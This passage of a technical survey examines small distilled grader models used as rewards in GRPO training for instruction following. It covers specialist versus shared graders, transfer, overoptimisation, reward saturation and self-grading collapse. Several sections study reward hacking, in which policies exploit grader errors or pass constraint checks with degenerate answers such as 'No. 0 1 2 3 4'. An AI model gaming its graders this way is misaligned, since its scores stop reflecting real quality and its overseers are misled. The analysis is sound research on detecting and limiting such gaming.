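- The judge may be more accurate when it has only one family to check.
- A judge that is too lenient about tone can still be useful in GRPO if it reliably gives the most condescending answer in a group the lowest score.
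- The style policy's score may simply have been lucky.

Human labels for each family would help decide between these explanations. Zeng and colleagues labelled 100 answers for soft constraints, about 14 per family if evenly spread, which is too few to reuse here.

TinyJudge's good final results don't show that these three constraint families work better than others would. There was no control run with specialists for three different families, such as layout, language and spatial constraints. If a policy trained that way did as well, the benefit would come from having small, focused graders, and the choice of families would matter little.

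### Constraint types absent from training

Peng and colleagues tested transfer by checking which types of constraint their VerIF policy improved on. They sort the constraints in VerInstruct into five types (length, keywords, format, content and style), while IFEval has nine, several of which VerInstruct doesn't list. After training, the policy did clearly better on most of IFEval's types. The exceptions were requirements about how an answer starts or ends, and the choice of language, where the score was already 100%. Gains were larger on types that the training data covered, such as length and keywords. This is consistent with the policy learning both a general tendency to follow constraints and some skills specific to the constraints it was trained on.

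However, "unseen" somewhat overstates how new these constraints were to the policy. VerInstruct's five labels are broad, but Peng and colleagues prompted for more specific kinds of constraint when generating the data, including a specific sentence at the beginning or end of the answer, forbidden expressions, and key phrases in capital letters. The policy had therefore been trained on something close to IFEval's start-and-end requirements, one of the two types on which it didn't improve.

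The results on other forms of instruction are more convincing. VerInstruct contains only single requests in English, but after training, Tülu 3 SFT also made large gains on Multi-IF, which uses multilingual conversations, and on SysBench, which tests whether models follow system prompts. A second policy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, rose from 32.7 to 41.9 on the third turn of Multi-IF and from 16.9 to 26.5 on SysBench. Transfer to open-ended requests was less consistent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model, Tülu's win rate rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, but the second policy's fell from 16.6% to 15.5%.

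*Autorubric* tests whether training on expert-written criteria transfers to hard constraints. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on about 320 requests, with an average of 7.4 criteria each, and Gemini graded all of them. On IFEval, the trained model did at least as well as before on eight of the nine constraint types, and its largest gain was 4.5 points, on punctuation. IFEval has only about 500 prompts across those types, so that gain is just a few more correct answers.

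In the demonstration's data, criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts remained unsolved. This makes sense because a policy that has learned to use a professional tone can do so in every answer, but rewarding it for correct facts doesn't teach it facts it lacks. Another possible explanation for the high CFBench scores of the style and structure policies is therefore that a 7B model can already meet such constraints but often doesn't.

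A team therefore doesn't need a grader for every kind of constraint, though it should expect smaller gains on the kinds it leaves out.

### Specialists or one shared grader

Zeng and colleagues compared three ways of arranging small graders: a specialist for each of the three families, one shared grader for those three, and one grader trained on all the constraint data. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each time. They measured precision against Gemini 3.0 Pro's verdicts, and the last column is the mean of the IFEval and CFBench scores.

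| Graders | Size | Precision | IFEval | CFBench | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 3 × 0.6B | 0.852 | 82.8 | 54 | 68.41 |
| | 3 × 1.7B | 0.878 | 81.7 | 53 | 67.35 |
| | 3 × 4B | 0.913 | 82.6 | 55 | 68.81 |
| One for the three families | 1.7B | 0.820 | 80.1 | 51 | 65.54 |
| | 4B | 0.865 | 80.6 | 53 | 66.81 |
| One for all constraints | 1.7B | 0.699 | 78.7 | 46 | 62.37 |
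| | 4B | 0.751 | 81.7 | 46 | 63.85 |

With 4B models, the specialists score two points higher than the three-family grader on the policy average and almost five points higher in precision. But three 4B specialists have 12 billion parameters in total, three times as many as the shared grader. A fairer comparison is between three 0.6B specialists (1.8 billion parameters in total) and one shared 1.7B grader. The specialists still score higher, with 68.41 against 65.54 on the policy average and 0.852 against 0.820 in precision. They also take less compute to run, because each constraint goes to a single 0.6B model.

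The 2.9-point difference in the policy average is just under two standard errors, so it isn't conclusive by itself. Zeng and colleagues also built specialists on two older Qwen2.5 models, and the policies trained with them averaged 67.68 and 67.72. But all five sets of specialists produced a better policy than either of the shared graders for the same families. If using specialists made no difference, this would happen about one time in 21.

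The shared grader trained on the specialists' combined data, so a lack of examples doesn't explain its lower precision. A small model may not have the capacity to learn three standards well, or updates that help it judge structure may make it worse at judging tone. If capacity were the problem, the gap should narrow as models grow. It narrows from 5.8 points of precision at 1.7B to 4.8 at 4B, but that change is too small to show whether capacity is the cause.

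The grader for all constraints did much worse, and the reason is less clear. The 4B version's precision on the same three families was 0.751, 11 points below the three-family grader's and also below the 0.795 of Qwen3-32B, which had no training as a grader. It would be surprising if learning about layout and language made a 4B model this much worse at judging tone.

A difference in the training data seems a more likely cause. Zeng and colleagues describe the broad grader's data as the original mixed set, in which an instruction has about six constraints, some of them hard. The specialists were trained on instructions to which Gemini had added one soft constraint. If the broad grader was trained to judge whole instructions and then used to judge single constraints, its training didn't match its task. The paper also doesn't specify whether the policy in these runs was trained on the three families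 or on all of them. For both reasons, the five-point gap between 68.81 and 63.85 isn't good evidence against broad graders in general.

Joint training doesn't always reduce performance. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned to detect harmful content in German social media posts, in four subtasks. Some models trained on one subtask, and others trained on all four, with a prompt telling them which one to perform. The specialists performed about as well as the generalists. Sorting posts into fixed classes is simpler than checking an arbitrary constraint, but the result suggests that the specialists' advantage in TinyJudge may depend on the task or the training details.

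### Merging specialists

A team can also train specialists separately and then combine them into one model. *LexReward* (2026) does this for legal writing. It starts with one pretrained model, whose parameters are *θ*₀, and trains a separate copy to score each of three dimensions of an answer, one of which is style. If *θ_d* stands for the parameters of the copy for dimension *d*, the change that training made is

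$$\tau_d = \theta_d - \theta_0$$

The merged grader adds all three changes to the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_d \lambda_d \tau_d$$

where *λ_d* sets how strongly each change counts. This works best if the changes don't interfere, and in *LexReward* they pointed in largely unrelated directions (their cosine similarities, which would be 1 for identical directions, were low). An earlier family of graders, Prometheus 2, also used merging, and its developers found that it worked better than training one model on everything together.

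Merging would make it easier to add a constraint family to a grader, because the team could train one new specialist and merge it in without retraining the others. The team would still have to check that the grader hadn't become less accurate on the older families. Merging would save little memory with models of 0.6 billion parameters, but the saving would matter more with larger ones.

### Moving a grader to a new subject

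None of the comparisons between specialists and shared graders tests a grader on a constraint family missing from its training data. Zeng and colleagues could easily have done this by running each of their three specialists on the other two families' validation data.

The closest evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested whether probes trained on one subject worked on another. They trained one Qwen3-1.7B probe on science rubrics and another on medical rubrics, using 350 questions for training and 50 for choosing the layer and cut-off. They then tested both probes on 100 questions from each subject, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. The table also shows each probe's average error in predicting GPT-4o's overall score for an answer, and the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual scores, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly.

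| Tested on | Trained on | Macro-F1 | Average error in score | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Science | 0.754 | 0.187 | 0.720 |
| | Medicine | 0.702 | 0.240 | 0.580 |
| Medicine | Medicine | 0.782 | 0.140 | 0.620 |
| | Science | 0.718 | 0.091 | 0.789 |

Macro-F1 fell by 5.2 points when the subject changed to science and by 6.4 when it changed to medicine. Xie and colleagues give no margins of error for this test. Their main test had 300 questions and a 95% interval of about 1.6 points either way, which suggests nearly 3 points either way for 100 questions. The drops are therefore probably real, but their size is uncertain.

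On medicine, the science probe gave more wrong verdicts than the medical probe, but it predicted the overall scores better on both measures in the other two columns. This is possible because macro-F1 depends on the cut-off between yes and no, which Xie and colleagues had chosen using science questions. The overall score and the reward in GRPO use the probabilities without a cut-off. The science probe might therefore be the better grader for training a medical policy, despite its lower macro-F1. On science, the medical probe was worse than the science probe on all three measures.

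This suggests that a grader could be adapted to a new subject by choosing a new cut-off. A small set of labelled examples from that subject would be enough, even if it were too small for training. A reward built from probabilities may not need a new cut-off.

Transfer between subjects is an easier test than transfer between constraint families. The criteria in both sets of rubrics mostly concern whether an expert answer contains the right content, so the probe's task is much the same in each. Moving from a criterion like "states the correct formula" to one like "keeps a professional tone" would be a larger change. Xie and colleagues warn that dialogue and long instructions may need new training data.

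### Moving a grader to new sources of answers

The source of the answers may matter more than the subject. On the science test with answers from two unfamiliar models, the probe's score fell 9.4 points to 0.741, a larger drop than either change of subject caused. The probe still scored much higher on that test than the other two methods, Qwen3-1.7B's written verdicts (0.394) and its log-probability margin (0.424).

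A grader used in reinforcement learning faces this kind of change in every run, because the policy's answers change during training. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied how well graders perform when the answers come from better models. They used mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions with known solutions, and sorted models into weak and strong groups. On the mathematics problems, the weak models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the strong ones 42% to 50%. They trained three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to pick the correct answer from a pair of one right and one wrong. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a grader couldn't succeed by recognising the stronger model.

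Their measure of how well a grader lasts is

$$\text{FutureProof} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

where *J*_weak is a grader trained on the weak models' answers and Acc is its accuracy on answers from the strong or the weak group. On the mathematics problems, this was negative for all three graders and all three training methods.

Retraining graders on strong models' answers consistently improved their accuracy on those answers, so unfamiliarity accounts for at least part of their lower accuracy. Strong models' mistakes may also be harder for any grader to spot. Transfer in the opposite direction was easier, with graders trained on strong models' answers scoring weak models' answers almost as accurately as graders trained on weak models' answers, and sometimes more accurately. Training on both groups in turn made accuracy more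 even than training on either alone.

The graders were also less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions in their training data. Xie and colleagues' scores already reflect this drop in accuracy, because they kept the test questions out of the training data.

These graders compared pairs of answers for correctness, so the results may not carry over fully to single verdicts on tone. But the results suggest that a team should train its grader on answers from models at least as good as the policy it hopes to produce, or relabel some of the policy's answers partway through training. TinyJudge's specialists partly meet the first condition for the 7B policy, because their training data included answers from the 32B version of the same model. That data included no answers from a model stronger than the 32B policy.

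### The cost of adding a family

Zeng and colleagues list scalability as a limitation of TinyJudge because each new type of constraint requires another round of distillation and training. A layout grader, for example, must be distilled and trained separately even if a style grader already exists.

The teacher's fees are a small part of the cost. At the price Xie and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, labels for 300 questions cost about $3, so labels for seven families would cost about $20 if each family needed 300. Full fine-tuning may need more examples than a probe, but even ten times as many labels would cost only about $200. People's time probably costs more, because someone has to decide what belongs in the family and check that the teacher's labels make sense.

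Using specialist graders also requires a way to send each constraint to the right one. This is easy in VerInstruct, where every constraint has a category label. A real user's request has no such labels, so another model would have to sort its constraints first, and a mistake would send a constraint to a specialist that wasn't trained on that type. Some constraints also belong to two families, such as "Open with a joke", which concerns both style and position.

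Using many specialists could also take too much memory. *IF-CRITIC* (2025) sorts constraints into 6 main categories and 54 subcategories. One 0.6B specialist for each subcategory would add up to about 32 billion parameters, as many as the large judges that small graders are meant to replace. Grading would remain fast because only one specialist would have to run for each constraint, but all of them would have to be in memory.

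Probes would avoid most of this growth. A probe for Qwen3-1.7B has 2,049 parameters, so 54 probes would add about 110,000 to a single shared model. Xie and colleagues fitted one probe to all kinds of criteria and didn't test a separate probe for each kind, so it isn't known whether specialisation would help probes as it seems to help fine-tuned graders.

### Graders for any written criterion

The alternative to adding specialists is a grader that takes the criterion as part of its input and can, in principle, judge anything that can be put into words. Early attempts didn't generalise well. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) tested four fine-tuned graders on one another's test sets, which used different formats, such as scoring one answer or choosing between two. Each grader came close to GPT-4 in the format of its own training data and did worse in the others,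 while GPT-4 did well in all. The graders had also been trained only on single exchanges, and fell far behind GPT-4 on a test that used conversations with several turns.

Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, tried to solve this with more varied training data. Their graders have 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each takes a task, one or two answers and a written rubric, and returns an explanation and a score. They sampled 20,000 examples from 45 public sources and had DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning for each verdict. They discarded the examples where its verdict disagreed with the known label, which left about 14,000. For a smaller set, they also removed every example that Qwen3-4B got right all five times without reasoning, which left about 4,000 difficult ones.

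The comparison with Prometheus, an older 7B grader that also accepts written rubrics, shows what variety may contribute. The first row gives the Kendall correlation with the reference scores, and the other two give the accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts, on which guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Prometheus 7B | R3 4B | R3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeedbackBench (scores from written rubrics) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
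| BBH (reasoning) | 54.0 | 89.2 | 90.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 56.5 | 92.0 | 93.3 |

Prometheus won only on FeedbackBench, which comes from the same collection as its training data, and was barely better than guessing on the other two tests. Anugraha and colleagues conclude that it is specialised rather than robust. But FeedbackBench contains 1,000 rubrics that don't appear in the training data, so Prometheus generalised to new criteria when the format was familiar. R3's large lead on the other tests may also come largely from its newer starting models, because grading science answers requires some knowledge of science.

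R3 was much weaker on qualities that are a matter of judgement. When it scored news summaries for coherence, the Kendall correlation with human scores was 0.23 for the 4B grader and 0.38 for the 8B one, even though its training data included another collection of rated summaries. The correlation for GPT-4.1 mini was only 0.07, so the task is hard for large models too. Still, a grader that accepts any criterion may be accurate on only some of them. Grading coherence is also more like grading tone than grading the answer to a science question is.

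Anugraha and colleagues left using R3 as a reward for future work. Speed would be an obstacle, because R3 writes out its reasoning before each score. A general grader can also need more GPUs than the policy it grades. In the GRPO experiments in *IF-CRITIC*, 16 of the 24 GPUs ran the grader and the other 8 trained the policy.

General training can also leave a grader seriously weak at a specific kind of task. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues used only 4,000 pairs of answers to train graders for answers based on retrieved documents. Their 7-billion-parameter grader picked the better answer in 70.0% of cases. The best general-purpose reward model of the same type scored 59.7%, although it had 27 billion parameters and 80,000 training pairs.

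About 70% of the specialist's overall advantage over a general 8B reward model came from cases where the documents didn't contain the answer and the right response was to admit this. The specialist gave that response the higher score 66.4% of the time, compared with only 8.0% for the general model. Because 8.0% is far worse than guessing, a policy trained with the general model as its grader would learn to invent answers. The general model was better at judging the completeness of summaries, by 72.9% to 64.1%.

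A general grader can also be the starting point for a specialist. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) describes graders with 8 and 20 billion parameters, trained on many evaluation tasks, that worked both as graders in GRPO and as a basis for further domain-specific training. A team could therefore start with one general grader, test it on each relevant constraint family, and train specialists only for the families where it fails. At half a cent per answer, reference labels for a 200-answer test would cost about a dollar per family.

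## How graders fail under training pressure

A fixed test measures a grader on answers collected before training. Training moves the policy's answers towards whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not the grader is right, so a grading mistake that was rare on the test can become common by the end of the run.

Suppose 10% of the starting policy's answers to the bonsai instruction contain a real metaphor. Another 2% only mention bonsai in passing, but the grader wrongly accepts them too. It correctly rejects the other 88%, so its accuracy is 98%. If training removes the rejected answers and leaves the accepted ones in their old proportions, one in six of the remaining answers lacks a metaphor, and the same grader's accuracy falls to 83%. The real outcome would probably be worse, because a passing mention is easier to write than a metaphor. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues more generally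 that a grader's accuracy among the best answers determines how training turns out, and that its average error over all answers matters much less.

### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using what was essentially a distillation experiment. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained graders with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs, then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each grader and tracked both the grader's score and the gold model's score.

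The small grader's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call the decline overoptimisation. They plot it against *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

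$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant *α* sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and *β* sets how quickly the gains erode. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

Larger graders had a smaller *β*, while one value of *α* fitted every size. With the made-up values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, when *d* = 2.7. Lowering *β* to 0.4 moves the peak to 1.79, at *d* = 4.5. The two curves are equal at *d* = 1, so a short training run could show no difference between a small grader and a larger one.

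Graders of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs. A KL penalty, one of GRPO's two limits on how far the policy moves, had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the grader's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the grader may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors alone can't easily explain the decline, because if a grader's score is the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for high scores still raises the true score, only more slowly than the grader's scores indicate. *Reproducing, Analyzing,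 and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction by modeling a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise, and treating reward hacking as growth in the bias.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a reward model. It also points out that the 2022 experiments did not produce a scaling law for the amount of data.

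Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied graders that check separate criteria in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then regraded the answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly accepted and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

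| Grader and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, a grader that agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria was therefore wrong about most of the criteria it newly credited. Part of the rise may not be exploitation, because any grader flips some borderline verdicts between two checks, and these flips make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. But the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse on an outside medical test, HealthBench, where it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving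 at the end.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The grader accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, credited something the answer implied but never stated, or accepted an answer on the right topic without checking the precise claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same.

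One remedy is to label the policy's current answers and refit the grader during the run. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve predicts for this. If *k* successive graders each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, and *α* and *β* stay the same, the final gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Taken literally, the formula implies that four rounds would quadruple the best attainable score, at four times the distance. Gao and colleagues didn't test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. Better evidence for retraining comes from Singh and colleagues, whose graders became more accurate on strong models' answers after being retrained on them. Fresh labels would also be cheap, but none of the main studies of small graders relabelled answers during training.

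A separate, stronger evaluator can at least show when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, the training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint, although the panel's scores had peaked much earlier. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades the policy's answers every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family and tracks the gap between the two scores. At GPT-4o's price of half a cent per answer, regrading 100 answers every 20 steps would cost about $20 over 800 steps.

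*Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide a widening gap between the two judges' scores. That is true, but many biases aren't fixed. If both judges favour long answers, both scores will rise as answers get longer, and the gap may stay small.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In each of the four main runs, this measure followed the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

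### Saturation

The 8B probe in Xie and colleagues' study failed differently. It trained the weakest policy of the four probes despite having the best macro-F1 on the fixed science test (0.864). To find out why, the team examined eight groups of four answers from step 800 for each of three graders.

| Grader | Mean reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with every reward above 0.95 | Policy's final score from GPT-4o |
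|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 | 0.594 |

GRPO responds even to differences this small because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.9990, 0.9995, 0.9995 and 1.0000. The mean is 0.9995 and the standard deviation is about 0.00035, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Four answers to the bonsai instruction that satisfy two, three, three and four of its constraints get the same advantages. The update is equally strong in both cases, but in the first, it rests on a difference of 0.001 between the best and worst rewards, which may mean nothing.

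At this scale, the tiny constant that Zeng and colleagues add to the denominator affects the advantages. Because it is added under the square root, a constant of one millionth would shrink the outer advantages to about ±0.47. Depending on such details, a saturated grader gives the policy either a weak signal or a strong but nearly random one.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Accuracy in ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so a grader that gives 0.9995 to a poor answer and 1.0000 to a good one counts as perfect. For ordinary policy-gradient training, which doesn't divide by the spread, they prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

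$$\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}_y\, r(x, y)\right]\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is that of the grader's rewards *r* over the starting policy's answers *y* to a prompt *x*. Purely as an illustration, lowering the standard deviation from 0.032 to 0.0005 would multiply this bound by 16. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that a perfectly accurate grader can train more slowly than a very inaccurate one. The same grader can separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all, so saturation isn't a property of the grader alone.

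The 8B probe failed to separate good answers from one another, and it also gave almost full marks to a policy that GPT-4o scored at about half marks. One of that policy's answers consisted partly of repeated chat-formatting text, and GPT-4o gave it zero. Saturation here may therefore be the end point of overoptimisation, where the policy has settled on answers that the probe overrates. The 1.7B probe also overrated its policy, by about 0.27. These gaps are rough because the rewards and the final scores come from different questions.

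How the team fitted the probes may have contributed. They trained the reward probe on about 3,400 labels from 450 answers. If the 8B probe used the same data, it had more weights than examples, because the 8B model's hidden state has 4,096 entries. A linear classifier can then usually fit every training label, and its loss keeps falling as its probabilities approach 0 or 1. The 0.864 figure also comes from a probe fitted to far more data, so it may overstate the accuracy of the probe that graded the policy.

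All of this is based on eight groups, or 32 answers, from one run. Xie and colleagues offer saturation only as a possible explanation. The difference between the policies trained with the 1.7B and 8B probes is better established, at about 2.7 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. It could still shrink in a repeat run.

Their remedy was to choose a grader to suit the policy it trains. Research on other reward models supports this. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its fixed test predict well how useful a reward model is for picking the best of several finished answers. In reinforcement learning, however, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with the policy's improvement, and accuracy on prompts from the training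 set predicted that improvement much better.

Choosing a grader this way requires a separate training run for each candidate, which takes about nine hours when the grader is a small probe. It also overstates the best grader's score when, as here, the same 100 questions are used to both select and score it. A precaution that takes less compute is to log the spread of rewards within each group, which the run already calculates. If the 8B probe's rewards flattened early, the problem would have been visible in the log long before step 800.

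### A policy that grades itself

Dash and colleagues had the policy judge its own answers instead of using a separate grader. With one set of parameters for both jobs, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 by step 400. They call the failure "always-yes collapse" because the model comes to approve almost everything.

The expected reward for a prompt *x* shows how this happens:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\rho_\theta(x, y)$$

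Here *π* is the probability that the model writes answer *y*, *ρ* is the score it gives that answer, and both depend on the same parameters *θ*. An update can raise *J* by making better answers more probable or by raising the scores of the answers the model already writes, and the objective does not favour the first. A model is also likely to give high scores to the sort of answer it tends to write, so its grading errors are concentrated on the answers it has to grade.

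Freezing the grader prevents this, because *ρ* no longer changes with *θ*. When the grader was a frozen copy of the starting policy, the trained policy neither collapsed nor improved. TinyJudge's specialists, IF-Verifier-7B and the probes, including the 8B probe, also stay fixed during training. But a frozen grader keeps its original errors, and the policy can still move towards answers the grader overrates.

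Dash and colleagues also tried to stabilise self-grading. They trained the model on item verdicts with known labels, averaged several verdicts per item, and penalised "yes" verdicts on answers that had failed the checklist as a whole. This brought IFEval to 75.6 after 100 steps. Adding the policy's recent answers, labelled wherever its repeated verdicts mostly agreed, raised the score to 76.3, and increasing the votes from three to eight raised it to 77.0. These gains are small compared with the 82.4 that the policy reached in 200 steps with the external 20B grader. The runs stopped at step 100, so they don't show whether the stabilised model would have remained stable through step 400.

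### Accurate grading of an incomplete reward

A grader can check every constraint correctly and still train a worse policy if the constraints leave out something important. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, a study from October 2026, shows this with scripts as the only graders. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was given a request that called for an explanation containing exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check. Three large judge models rated this answer 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

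Training on such checks reinforces such answers. The study trained five configurations of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on Pyatkin's IFBench. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Average over five configurations | Constraint satisfaction | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Trained with scripts alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Trained with scripts and the study's remedy | 34.64 | 4.59 |

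On prompts where script-only training turned a failed check into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had passed all along, so the policy was cutting content even where passing didn't require it.

Small graders for soft constraints don't remove this weakness. An answer to the bonsai instruction could be short, well formatted, professional and full of pruning metaphors, yet teach the new colleague nothing about refactoring. TinyJudge's formula has no term for whether an answer explains its subject.

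More accurate grading doesn't remove it either. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. This balance probably encouraged the change in answers, though the team hasn't tested rubrics with a different one.

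The October study's remedy, CALIF, gives a bonus to answers that would make sense as replies to the bare request. It calculates ℓ, the average log-probability per token that the starting policy gives an answer when the constraints are missing from the prompt. It does the same for two answers written before training, one to the full instruction (ℓ₀) and one to the request alone (ℓ₁). If *v* is the share of checks that the answer passes, then in the usual case, where ℓ₀ is no higher than ℓ₁, the reward is

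$$r = \begin{cases} v & \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[v > 0] & \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The upper limit matters because a more probable reply is not always a better one. In the study, Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself when it was rewarded directly for probability. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

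CALIF keeps quality at its starting level but gives up more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction. This is still a better tradeoff than a stronger KL penalty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the penalty restored the original quality only when constraint satisfaction fell to 23.0, barely above the starting 22.2, whereas CALIF reached 28.8. On broader instruction-following tests, CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while scripts alone did so in 14.

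A more direct remedy is to use a quality judge alongside the constraint checks. The study gave the same bonus of 0.1 whenever a judge scored a response above that judge's average.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: constraints | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B, reasoning: constraints | Qwen3-4B, reasoning: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 | 43.3 | 4.95 |
| Starting policy as judge | 28.1 | 4.64 | 39.3 | 5.23 |
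| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 26.9 | 5.43 | 41.0 | 5.32 |

Training with the 30B judge produced slightly better answers and slightly lower compliance than training with CALIF. The 30B judge had an advantage on quality because it used the same scoring prompt as the final evaluation. The 4B judge came close to it on quality without any distillation, which suggests that a small distilled quality grader could do this job, though the study didn't train one.

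A judge may be safer for soft constraints. For example, an explanation of refactoring that uses a bonsai metaphor is an unlikely reply to a plain request about refactoring. If the starting policy ignored the metaphor, its answer would set a high ℓ₀, and a policy that later learned to use the metaphor would not receive CALIF's bonus for doing so.

### Errors inherited from the teacher

Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's labels as true by definition. They name this as the main limitation of their work, because real labels can also differ from what people want. A distilled grader differs from its teacher, which itself differs from what people want.

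The second kind of error is harder to detect. If TinyJudge's style specialist has learned from Gemini 3.0 Pro to pass condescending answers as professional, the policy will learn to write them. Regrading with Gemini would not reveal the error, and fresh labels from Gemini would repeat it. The policy scores that Xie and colleagues report have the same weakness, because GPT-4o supplied both the scores and the probe's training labels. When GPT-5 regraded a sample of stored answers, its average score was within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. This makes a general difference in leniency between the two models unlikely, but it doesn't show whether a policy trained towards GPT-4o's labels had learned to write answers that GPT-4o overrates.

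The three specialists that Zeng and colleagues call an ensemble can't correct one another's errors, because one judges tone, one structure and one content. In an ordinary ensemble, several graders judge the same thing. If three graders are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority verdict is wrong only 2.8% of the time. With three specialists that have the same independent error rate, at least one of the three verdicts is wrong 27% of the time.

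A true ensemble would need several graders per family, and their errors would have to differ. Three style graders trained on Gemini's verdicts would average out some of their own mistakes but keep the ones they learned from Gemini. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models that differed only in fine-tuning and others that also differed in pretraining. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, but several hacks survived because every member had the same weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, but with long training the group's reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics fell. The same happened with a single evaluator. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B made a nearly identical mix of mistakes, which also suggests that models from one company, at least,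 share many of their errors.

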